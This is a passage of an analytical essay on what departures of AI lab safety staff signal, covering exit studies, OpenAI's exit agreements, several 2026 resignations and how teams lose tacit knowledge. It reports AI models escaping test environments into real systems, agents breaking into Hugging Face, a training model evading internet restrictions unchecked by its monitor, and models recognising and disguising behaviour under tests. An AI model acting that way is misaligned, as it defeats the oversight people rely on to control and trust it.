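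A director's exit might itself have caused the trouble by weakening the board. To check, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who had died in office. If vacancies were the cause, bad events should have followed these deaths too. They generally didn't, which suggests that the other directors left because they saw trouble coming. But the researchers couldn't rule out that losing a director contributed to extreme falls in share price. With so few deaths, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

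Directors are a fair comparison because they too see information that outsiders don't, have a duty to notice problems and have a reputation to lose if they stay too long. But a board seat is part-time work, so a director who resigns gives up less than someone who leaves a career. Directors also see the whole company's accounts, while a safety researcher may know only one team's results. And a researcher may leave because of a belief about the whole AI industry, in which case the departure is little evidence of whether this lab has become worse since last year.

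The outcomes are even harder to compare. Courts, regulators and stock exchanges keep records of lawsuits, restatements and prices, so researchers can check whether a director's exit was a good warning. No one keeps similar records of AI safety failures. The true ratio for safety staff could be higher than 1.2, because they work directly on the problem, or lower, because AI researchers have many ordinary reasons to change jobs.

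### Employees who leave and share prices

Ordinary employees also seem to know things that investors don't. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and colleagues, 2021) compared the flow of staff into and out of large American companies with the companies' later share returns. The 2020 version used the LinkedIn profiles of 1,028,356 employees, covering jobs held between 1985 and 2016.

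Each month, the researchers ranked companies by net outflow, which is leavers minus joiners as a share of the workforce. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the 25% of companies with the lowest outflow and betting against the 25% with the highest. This strategy earned about 5% a year (0.42% a month) more than standard measures of risk could explain. Financial analysts also tended to overestimate the profits of companies that were losing staff. Exits alone predicted returns better than hires alone did.

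The movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns, but those of finance staff, office administrators and consultants didn't. People close to the product apparently saw problems that people in supporting roles missed. The effect was much stronger in the first three years after a company listed its shares, at about 1.1% a month, when investors still knew little about it. AI labs disclose little about their inner workings, so their staff may have a similar advantage over outsiders.

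But these are averages across hundreds of companies, and a single company's share price can easily move by 0.42% in an hour, so one firm's exits would be a very poor guide to its future. Also, the trouble employees anticipated was financial, mainly higher operating costs. A lab's profits could rise while its safety got worse, and staff who expected this might be tempted to stay for the shares.

The researchers also asked former employees why they had left. The 169 people who answered gave their employer's future prospects an average importance of 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.62 for personal circumstances. But only about 16% of the people contacted for the survey replied, and those who left because of a worry may have been more willing to answer.

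Losing employees to better jobs may even improve a firm's reputation among potential recruits, as *Let them go?* (Tan and Rider, 2017) proposed. A lab whose researchers go on to run institutes or found companies could lose many people because it trains them well. An outsider should therefore find out where people went before counting them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The calculations so far assume that outsiders hear leavers' honest reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made this unlikely. That month, Vox reported that they forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo had, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). This equity was probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage from Vox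 that Willison (2024) reproduced.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, in which he admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published leaked documents showing that the company had pressured departing employees over their equity, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024).

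On 23 May the company wrote to former staff that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released a majority of them from the ban on criticism, as Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Some former employees may have remained bound by it.

The affair makes OpenAI's earlier exits harder to interpret. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) mentions the agreements as one likely reason why Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike explained so little when they left in mid-May. The agreements can explain at most three days of silence from Leike, because he then publicly criticised the company's priorities. Sutskever's friendly farewell is more ambiguous, because someone bound by such terms could have written the same message as someone with no complaint.

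### What silence means

How much an outsider can learn from a silent exit depends on how free the leaver was to speak. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of people who are free to speak would complain in public after leaving a lab with worsening safety, compared with 10% after leaving a lab without this problem. In the earlier example, the estimate stood at 38% after one exit. If the leaver could speak freely and says nothing, it should fall to about 22%.

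If an exit agreement silences nine out of ten people who would have complained, 94% of leavers from the first lab say nothing, as do 99% of leavers from the second. Silence is then almost equally common at both labs, so it lowers the estimate only to 37%. A complaint would still raise the estimate to 79%, because complaints remain six times as common at the lab with the problem. An agreement like OpenAI's therefore mainly weakens what outsiders can infer from quiet departures.

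Even without such an agreement, people often leave quietly. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined a smaller set of director departures that firms announced when they had no other important news. Only two of the surprise departures in this set came with a statement that the director had disagreed with management. Most of the others came with no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments.

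Directors have good reasons to be vague about why they resign. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* that directors may own the firm's shares, do business with it or want seats on other boards. The published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, found evidence that directors obscure why they are leaving, and that resignations are more common before a firm does badly. A resignation may be an unintended warning even when the director claims to be too busy to stay. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) argues that open protest is valuable because it tells shareholders what the board already knows.

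Safety researchers have similar motives and a few of their own. They promise to keep technical information confidential, so someone who resigns over a particular test result may be able to describe it only in general terms, unless whistleblower law protects the disclosure. They may not want to hurt former teammates, whose shares could lose value after public criticism. Many also hope to work with the same people again, since the field is small.

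A former employee who has joined a rival, founded a company or started a campaign may benefit if the old employer looks reckless, and so might complain even about a lab with no unusual problem. The complaint may still be true, but an outsider learns less from hearing it.

Outsiders also get a distorted view of what leavers say, because the press selects which departures to cover. Fahlenbrach and colleagues decided not to use newspaper stories to identify director departures, because newspapers rarely cover directors who leave and favour the best-known ones. People who follow AI labs through the news have only this kind of sample.

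### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training new models at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic's staff believed no rival would be as careful.

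He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He expected AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, which summarizes his posts, reports that he had heard people in the industry express much more fear in private than in public. He thought a private company should not decide by itself, in its internal chat, to start such a process.

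Stanciuc notes that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, only of doing too little under too much pressure. In an interview with Axios the next day (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He mentioned possible shortcuts in oversight and described models that regularly recognise when someone is testing them. He also thought Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI and China might be excessive and helped it justify pushing ahead.

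According to the interview, Coxon resigned after only four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of its shares. People who had earlier left other labs had often worked there for years, presumably long enough to keep their shares. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him some financial interest in a rival, though he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

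The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described what Coxon had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought Coxon knew Anthropic much better than he did.

#### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Colleagues publicly supported Coxon, two of them within about a day. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Marks thought researchers could nudge models towards better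 behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

Hubinger and Marks's support is good evidence that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. Both had far better access to safety work than he did, and both were criticising the state of their own field while their employer prepared to sell shares to the public. They had read Coxon's posts before they wrote, so their statements were not strictly independent of his, but they were reporting their own beliefs.

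The case that safety at Anthropic was getting worse is much weaker. Hubinger and Marks described a problem that nobody had solved, which could have been just as true a year earlier. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent already gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon's belief alone can't explain why he left, because others who shared it stayed. Unlike them, he thought he should no longer take part.

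His admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves some weight, because it made his case less dramatic. But after four months in a different part of the company, he might have missed such a compromise if it had happened.

#### The response

The Associated Press reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently announced that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger's defence of Anthropic's efforts was the closest thing to a reply that week, but it was one employee's opinion.

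By late November, Anthropic had placed outside evaluators inside the company, delayed the training of its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* by Zarkesh (2026), another former employee. Zarkesh does not connect these changes with Coxon, and they had other likely causes. That summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems, and both companies had paused some of their work. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

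Coxon's huge audience on X included politicians. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Lori Trahan, who had already introduced a bill on advanced models, urged Congress to act. It also reports that some commentators doubted Coxon's claims. As a test of Anthropic's sincerity, the investor Azeem Azhar proposed that if the company believed AI could be so dangerous, it should tell investors about the risk in its share listing documents.

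This reaction didn't make Coxon's claims more likely to be true. Senators had no more insight into Anthropic than other outsiders, and people who share a post may be responding to its subject more than to its evidence. Azhar's test was more useful, because a company that leaves a serious risk out of such documents can face legal consequences.

### A letter three months later

Shaya Zarkesh published the letter on 26 November 2026, about three months after quitting Anthropic. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and risen to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Like Coxon, Zarkesh was not on the safety staff.

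Three months before the letter was late August, so Zarkesh probably left before Coxon announced his resignation. Someone who ordered the exits by the dates of the two statements would get them backwards, and might conclude that Coxon's exit had prompted Zarkesh's.

The delay also affects what an outsider can infer from the letter. Zarkesh left partly because of doubts about whether Anthropic made the world better. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and was surprised by how much they changed the view from outside. Some of the conviction in the letter therefore developed after the exit. Zarkesh presents this as an advantage, because shared biases were hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who had them too. That may be right, but the letter shows what Zarkesh thought by November, which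 is not necessarily what an honest exit interview would have recorded in August.

Zarkesh mainly argues that Anthropic's good intentions make compromise easier. If employees believe that their lab is more responsible than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to relax safety principles that might slow it down. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also gives the company much credit for its alignment research and for the recent sacrifices described above.

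Unlike most of Coxon's claims, two of Zarkesh's concern policies that anyone can check. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities work under certain conditions. The other is that it reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store business customers' exchanges with its models. Because outsiders can read the policies themselves, the resignation adds little beyond the fact that someone who knew the company from inside found competitive pressure a convincing explanation for the changes.

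Both former employees thought Anthropic was too suspicious of OpenAI and China, and that this suspicion helped it justify racing. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently. One may have influenced the other, since they worked at the same company for part of 2026 and Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's interview appeared. But Zarkesh had led a team and stayed almost two years, and so would have had plenty of opportunity to form the same opinion independently.

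### What makes an exit more informative

An exit tells an outsider more when:

- The leaver had access to the work in question. The head of a testing team knows whether managers act on bad results, and someone from another department may know only what colleagues say about it.
- The leaver was senior enough to see how the lab makes decisions. In the study of share returns, the movements of experienced employees and middle managers were among the informative ones.
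- Leaving was expensive. Coxon gave up shares two months before he would have received them, which makes it less likely that he left on a whim, though people can pay a high price for a mistaken belief.
- The leaver makes specific claims that others can check, such as a missing test, a broken promise of computing power or a change to a published policy.
- Several people give the same account without having conferred. Two such people can be better evidence than ten who discussed their reasons before resigning.

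## What knowledge leaves with the people?

When safety staff leave, the lab keeps their code, test results and reports, but it may lose the know-how that made them useful. In ordinary workplaces, higher turnover is linked to only slightly worse performance, but people who worked closely with someone who left can be less productive for years. Clustered departures make the loss worse, because the colleague who could have taken over a task may leave in the same month.

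### Written, tacit and shared knowledge

Much of what a safety team knows is written down, including test questions, scores and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. A new researcher can learn this without meeting the person who wrote it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea famous, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced red-teamer may sense that a model is about to stop refusing a request without being able to say why. People could write down a lot of other tacit knowledge in an afternoon, but they don't because everyone who needs it already has it.

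In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was public, yet Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from publications alone. The ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one running.

A safety team might lose knowledge of this kind in several ways:

- **Why someone built a test as they did.** Suppose a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons leaves out an obvious group of questions. Its author may have dropped them because the answers are in any textbook, or because the questions were too dangerous to show to outside graders. A successor who doesn't know the reason may put them back, or may trust the test to cover something it never covered.
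- **Which results were artefacts**, meaning that the test setup produced them and not the model. A model might score close to zero on a hacking test because the test computer had blocked a tool it needed. Colleagues who were there ignore the score. Someone who finds it in a spreadsheet two years later may conclude that the next model's ability has suddenly jumped.
- **What the lab promised at an earlier launch.** Published commitments are easy to look up. But a manager may also have agreed in a meeting to repeat a test before the model got access to new tools, and if everyone who remembers this has left, nobody will notice when the lab skips the test.

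Teams also depend on transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for knowing who knows what. A researcher doesn't need to remember how the cyber tests work if she knows which colleague does. This lets a team hold far more knowledge than any one member, but when that colleague leaves, the researcher is left without the knowledge or the person she would have asked for it.

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) had groups of three assemble a radio. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the steps and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone. In a follow-up, Moreland and colleagues trained people in groups and then shuffled them into new ones. The shuffled groups did no better than people who had trained alone, so the advantage had come from knowing particular partners. Because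 assembling a radio is far simpler than testing an AI model, we can't use these experiments to estimate how much a safety team would lose. But they suggest that a lab can lose something by breaking up a team even if every member stays.

Some safety jobs depend largely on this kind of knowledge. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Safety* describes someone who combines information from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff to make sure the company deals with every risk of a new model. A newcomer could read the procedure on the first day, but would need longer to learn whose doubts to take seriously.

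Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, may have had a similar role. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) describes him as the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate a serious security incident. OpenAI could name another contact within a day, but that person would still have to find out which engineers can answer which questions, and the investigators would have to decide whether to trust the new contact.

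### When several people leave at once

Imagine a safety team of eight in which exactly two people know each procedure. Eight people can form 28 different pairs. Suppose each pair shares one procedure, so that there are 28 in all. If $k$ people leave at once, nobody is left who knows the procedures that two of the leavers shared, and the share lost is

$$\frac{\binom{k}{2}}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{k(k-1)}{56}$$

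| People who leave at once | Procedures nobody knows any more | Procedures only one person still knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 (25%) |
| 2 | 1 (3.6%) | 12 (43%) |
| 3 | 3 (11%) | 15 (54%) |
| 4 | 6 (21%) | 16 (57%) |

Twice as many exits, four instead of two, cost the team six times as many procedures.

If the same four people leave one at a time, the team can avoid losing any procedures. After the first exit, seven procedures each have only one person who knows them. If those people each teach a colleague before the next exit, two people again know every procedure, and the team can repeat this after the second and third exits. Even if the team passes on only half of the at-risk procedures each time, it loses an average of 2.5 procedures (9%) over four exits in random order, compared with 21% when all four leave together.

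A cluster also makes later handovers harder. After four people leave at once, each of the remaining four is the only person who knows four of the procedures. They need to teach these to one another while doing the work of eight people.

Real teams don't share knowledge so evenly. Suppose the eight people work in four fixed pairs, and each pair knows seven procedures that nobody else does. If two people leave at random, they are unlikely to be partners, and the average loss is still 3.6%. But if two partners leave together, the team loses seven procedures, or 25%. A cluster therefore does the most damage when exits spread between close collaborators, as they would if contagion followed working ties. If a third person knew each procedure, four simultaneous exits from the evenly mixed team would destroy 7% of the procedures instead of 21%.

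*When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* (Hausknecht and Holwerda, 2013) criticises turnover rates for hiding such differences. Four exits from a team of eight give a rate of 50%, whether they happen in one week or over a year. Hausknecht and Holwerda would also look at how the exits were spread over time and across positions, and how capable the leavers, the remaining members and the newcomers are. Position matters for the same reason as pairs do. Four exits could take one person from each of four specialities, or everyone who works on biological risk.

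### How much performance falls on average

*Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined results from 110 independent samples of organisations and found a correlation of −.15 between turnover and performance. An organisation with turnover one standard deviation above average would therefore be expected to perform 0.15 standard deviations below average, at about the 44th percentile instead of the 50th.

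The correlation varied with the kind of exit. It was −.15 for voluntary turnover and −.17 for layoffs, but only −.01 for dismissals. Employers presumably dismiss mostly people whose work was poor, so those exits do little harm. The dismissal figure is a poor guide to what happens when a lab dismisses specialists whose work nobody has faulted.

*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) found an even weaker relationship, with an average correlation of −.03 across 48 samples. The correlation varied with the industry, the type of employee and how researchers measured performance. Both results give reason to doubt that a few resignations will cripple an organisation.

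Neither review can establish whether departures cause poor performance, since people also leave organisations that are already doing badly. Most of the organisations also measured their performance in sales, profits or service, where a decline soon becomes visible. If a safety team stops noticing a certain type of risk, its output may look the same until something goes wrong.

Factory work offers an example of such a delay. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, by Moon, Bergemann and colleagues, traced more than 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them. Many workers quit just after payday, and devices made in those weeks later failed about 10% more often than devices made just before payday, when few people quit. Nobody could see the difference when the devices left the factory, and it appeared only after they had reached customers. Assembly workers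 are easier to replace than safety researchers, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to AI labs, but a similar delay might occur there.

### People who lose a close collaborator

People leave failing organisations, so a decline after they go may have other causes. Studies of sudden deaths avoid this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined how co-authors fared after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline was concentrated among those who had worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died. Working in the same building made little difference.

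Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found a larger effect among American inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*. They used tax and patent records to compare inventors whose co-inventors had died early with similar inventors whose collaborators had lived. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The loss came mainly from close-knit teams. Long-term collaborators apparently build up something together that neither can quickly recreate with a new partner.

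This seems to conflict with the German study of worker deaths, in which the remaining employees' pay rose. But a company can pay someone more for taking over a dead colleague's tasks, while nobody can take over that colleague's role in a partnership. Both effects could occur on one safety team.

Evidence from deaths probably overstates what a lab loses when someone resigns, since a person who resigns can still answer questions by phone. How much this helps depends on how they left. A researcher who has moved to a rival may have to be careful about what they discuss, and the company is unlikely to call someone it accused of mishandling information.

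Deaths also usually remove one person at a time. The best evidence on many people leaving at once comes from Germany in 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scholars from the universities. Some departments lost several of their best scientists within months, while others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Those who had lost excellent colleagues from their own department published about as much as those who had lost none.

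This result is evidence against the idea that a departure harms everyone nearby, but an earlier version of the paper reported an exception. Physicists who lost a co-author of average quality published about an eighth less, and chemists about a sixth less. The studies of deaths also found that the harm fell on collaborators.

Departments as a whole fared worse than the scientists who stayed in them. Waldinger's later *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations for decades, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations temporarily. Departments that lost star scientists did especially badly because they had trouble attracting other good ones.

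A lab that loses its best-known safety researchers might therefore find that the remaining staff, except the leavers' co-authors, work as well as before, and that its main problem is hiring. The comparison has limits. German universities under the Nazis couldn't recruit freely, and the scientists who stayed had worries beyond their research. Academics in the 1930s often worked alone, while a modern safety team shares code and experiments every day, so I would expect more of its members to count as close collaborators.

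### Software projects that lose their main developers

Software projects are a good test of how much written records can preserve, because all the code and the history of every change survive. Programmers use the term "truck factor" for the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would leave a project in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates this number by identifying each file's main authors and counting how many people would have to leave before more than half the files had no main author left. Of 133 popular open-source projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

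For *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all of these key developers. New developers took over 128 of them (41%). The other 59% did not recover, although anyone could read their code. Some of these may have been finished or out of fashion, so not every failure can be blamed on lost knowledge.

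In the projects that survived, many of the new developers had already been using the software and knew it was at risk when they began to contribute. A lab may have similarly good replacements in other teams that use the safety team's tests, or among outside evaluators.

Paid developers in large companies face the same problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. The average loss was a bad guide to the worst case, in which leavers abandoned more than three times the expected amount of code. Simple truck-factor estimates exaggerated the danger, however, and having suitable successors reduced the expected loss by at most 15%.

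### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay the *Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had left the week before, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). That report's headline describes him as the head of OpenAI's safety systems team, but he led only the team's transparency group.

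He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). 程 calls him the main author of the framework's second version, which covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must consider whether to keep developing it.

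OpenAI's safety reports, called system cards, can be dozens of pages long, and much of the work of writing them is choosing words. When OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, tests suggested that it was close to the High level for biology, and someone had to decide how to explain to the public what "close" meant.

Robinson's knowledge was unusually concentrated because he had worked both on the rules and on the reports that described how models measured up to them. He could have explained why a threshold was worded as it was and how colleagues had interpreted it at earlier launches. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor*, a job advertisement for the same group, says the editor would work with researchers, evaluators, red-teamers, lawyers, policy experts, and communications and launch teams. After 12 launches, Robinson must have known whom to ask in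 most of these groups. He also wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The company had grown so fast that few others could have remembered the first of those launches.

#### His criticisms

Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they failed again. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) recounts how a model in training got around its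 internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, although OpenAI had designed it to do so.

He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote in a passage that Constantin quotes.

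Robinson also thought that researchers needed a better science of alignment before they built much more capable models. He said that the industry's measures of how well models match human values are coarse, and that a model may already be able to recognise a test and disguise its behaviour. He cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and who saw a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano was right, researchers might not get a second attempt.

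He had thought about staying to push for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

That remark also matters for knowledge, because people who move straight from one launch to the next are unlikely to spend a week writing down what they learned from the last one. Robinson did not say that his own handover suffered, and I know of no evidence that it did.

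#### How OpenAI and others replied

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Pusateri also listed improvements under way, including better security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. These measures address some of the failures Robinson described, but not his complaint about whom OpenAI hires.

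According to Constantin, OpenAI shelved a launch that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A bad test result could therefore still stop a launch. But Robinson had left only days earlier, so this doesn't prove that the work can continue without him.

Many readers were more interested in his motives. 爱范儿 reports that some commenters on the forum Hacker News suspected he had waited until he was rich to discover his conscience, while others replied that having the money to speak out doesn't make someone wrong. Robinson disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, and said the decision to speak was his alone.

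He was well placed to judge how OpenAI prepared for launches, since he had taken part in 12. His claim about colleagues' backgrounds is weaker evidence, because he could easily have worked at a company that size without meeting a former nuclear engineer. He had no more access than other safety staff to information about whether future models might escape control.

#### What OpenAI may have lost

程 reported, citing Business Insider, that OpenAI had not announced a successor when the news broke. OpenAI had also been looking for its first safety transparency editor, and the post was apparently still open. The reports did not necessarily get worse, since the other members of Robinson's team may have known most of what he knew. If so, his departure was like the first exit from the team of eight, after which the team still had all its knowledge but some of it was known to only one person.

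His exit would be more serious if he alone knew, for example, what OpenAI had told a government or an outside tester before a particular launch. Only the company can find out whether he did, but outsiders can compare later safety reports with the 12 he oversaw and check whether any test, definition or commitment has disappeared without explanation.

### What could replace the lost knowledge?

Good documentation is the obvious remedy. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) examined 48 months of records from 268 shops in a retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but it did no measurable harm in shops whose managers insisted on standard procedures.

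Some safety work is similar. A lab runs many of the same tests on each new model, and a checklist can preserve the steps, the known artefacts and the promises from earlier launches. OpenAI seems to be working on this. The advertised editor would build systems "that make the next ten explanations easier to produce", and OpenAI lists "continuity" among the aims of its transparency work. But shops sell much the same things every year, whereas a safety team also has to notice when a new model makes an old procedure useless. A checklist can make that harder if people follow it without understanding it.

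Some knowledge is also lost because nobody knows they should write it down. In the 2000s, the US government tried to make more Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Even after engineers reconstructed the process, the product didn't work properly. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in and modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a thorough handover would not have passed this on.

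Fast hiring works best for replacing general skills. Someone who has built tests for dangerous capabilities at another lab can build them at OpenAI, and may know about mistakes that OpenAI hasn't made yet. But new hires won't know which of OpenAI's old results to distrust, unless they used to work there or have already worked with the company as outside evaluators. Unlike replacing one person, hiring fast after a cluster of departures can leave a team half new, and the newcomers then can't learn who knows what, because hardly anyone knows much yet.

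Turnover can also increase what an organisation knows. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) simulated an organisation whose members learn from one another, and found that moderate turnover made it more knowledgeable in the long run. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their knowledge overlapped less with what everyone else already believed.

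Real-world evidence for this also comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which returns to the deaths of eminent life scientists. After a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. A safety team could have the same problem if its founder believes too firmly in one kind of test. If OpenAI gave Robinson's job to someone from aviation or nuclear power, it would lose his memory of the 12 launches and gain the experience he thought it lacked.

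New staff help most by re-examining methods and assumptions, but they can't recover a forgotten promise, and they need someone to tell them what the team has already tried.

AI agents, which now do much of a lab's technical work, affect how much knowledge is lost more than any of these. An agent can read years of code, test logs and internal messages in a few hours. If anyone wrote "ignore this score, the tool was blocked", it can find the message, and it may spot the blocked tool in the logs even if nobody mentioned it. It can also rebuild a lost test far faster than a new employee could. In the team of eight, an agent with access to good records would act as an extra member who knows every written procedure and stays when others leave. Some of the losses in the older studies, especially the studies of software projects, would probably be smaller today.

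An agent can't look up what people only said aloud. It may also give a convincing reason for an old decision that isn't the real one. That could do more harm than giving no answer, because people would stop looking for the real reason. Colleagues who were there could catch the error, but after a cluster of departures they may all be gone. An agent also doesn't inherit a leaver's standing with executives.

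If models can recognise tests and hide what they do, as Robinson feared, a lab also takes a risk when it lets a model explain, repair or design the tests for its successors. Somebody has to check the model's work, which takes much of the judgement that left with the staff. Relying on models could make that judgement rarer, because researchers acquire it partly by building tests and seeing them fail. If models do all the building, a team may end up with tests that none of its members ever fully understood.

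## Did safety work weaken after the departures, and where did the capacity go?

OpenAI's safety work got worse in several visible ways in the year after the 2024 departures. The company gave testers less time, released a model without a safety report and dropped some of its written promises. But in August 2026, it paused some training over safety concerns for the first time. Nobody can say how much of the decline the departures caused, because the pressures that drove people out may also have weakened the work directly. Many of the people who left still work on AI safety, though usually without access to OpenAI's unreleased models or any say in when it launches them.

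### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't regularly publish how many people work on safety, which would be the obvious measure. Kokotajlo's count for Fortune (2024) covered only AGI safety, while Kolter's 2026 count covered every kind of safety work, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose or fell.

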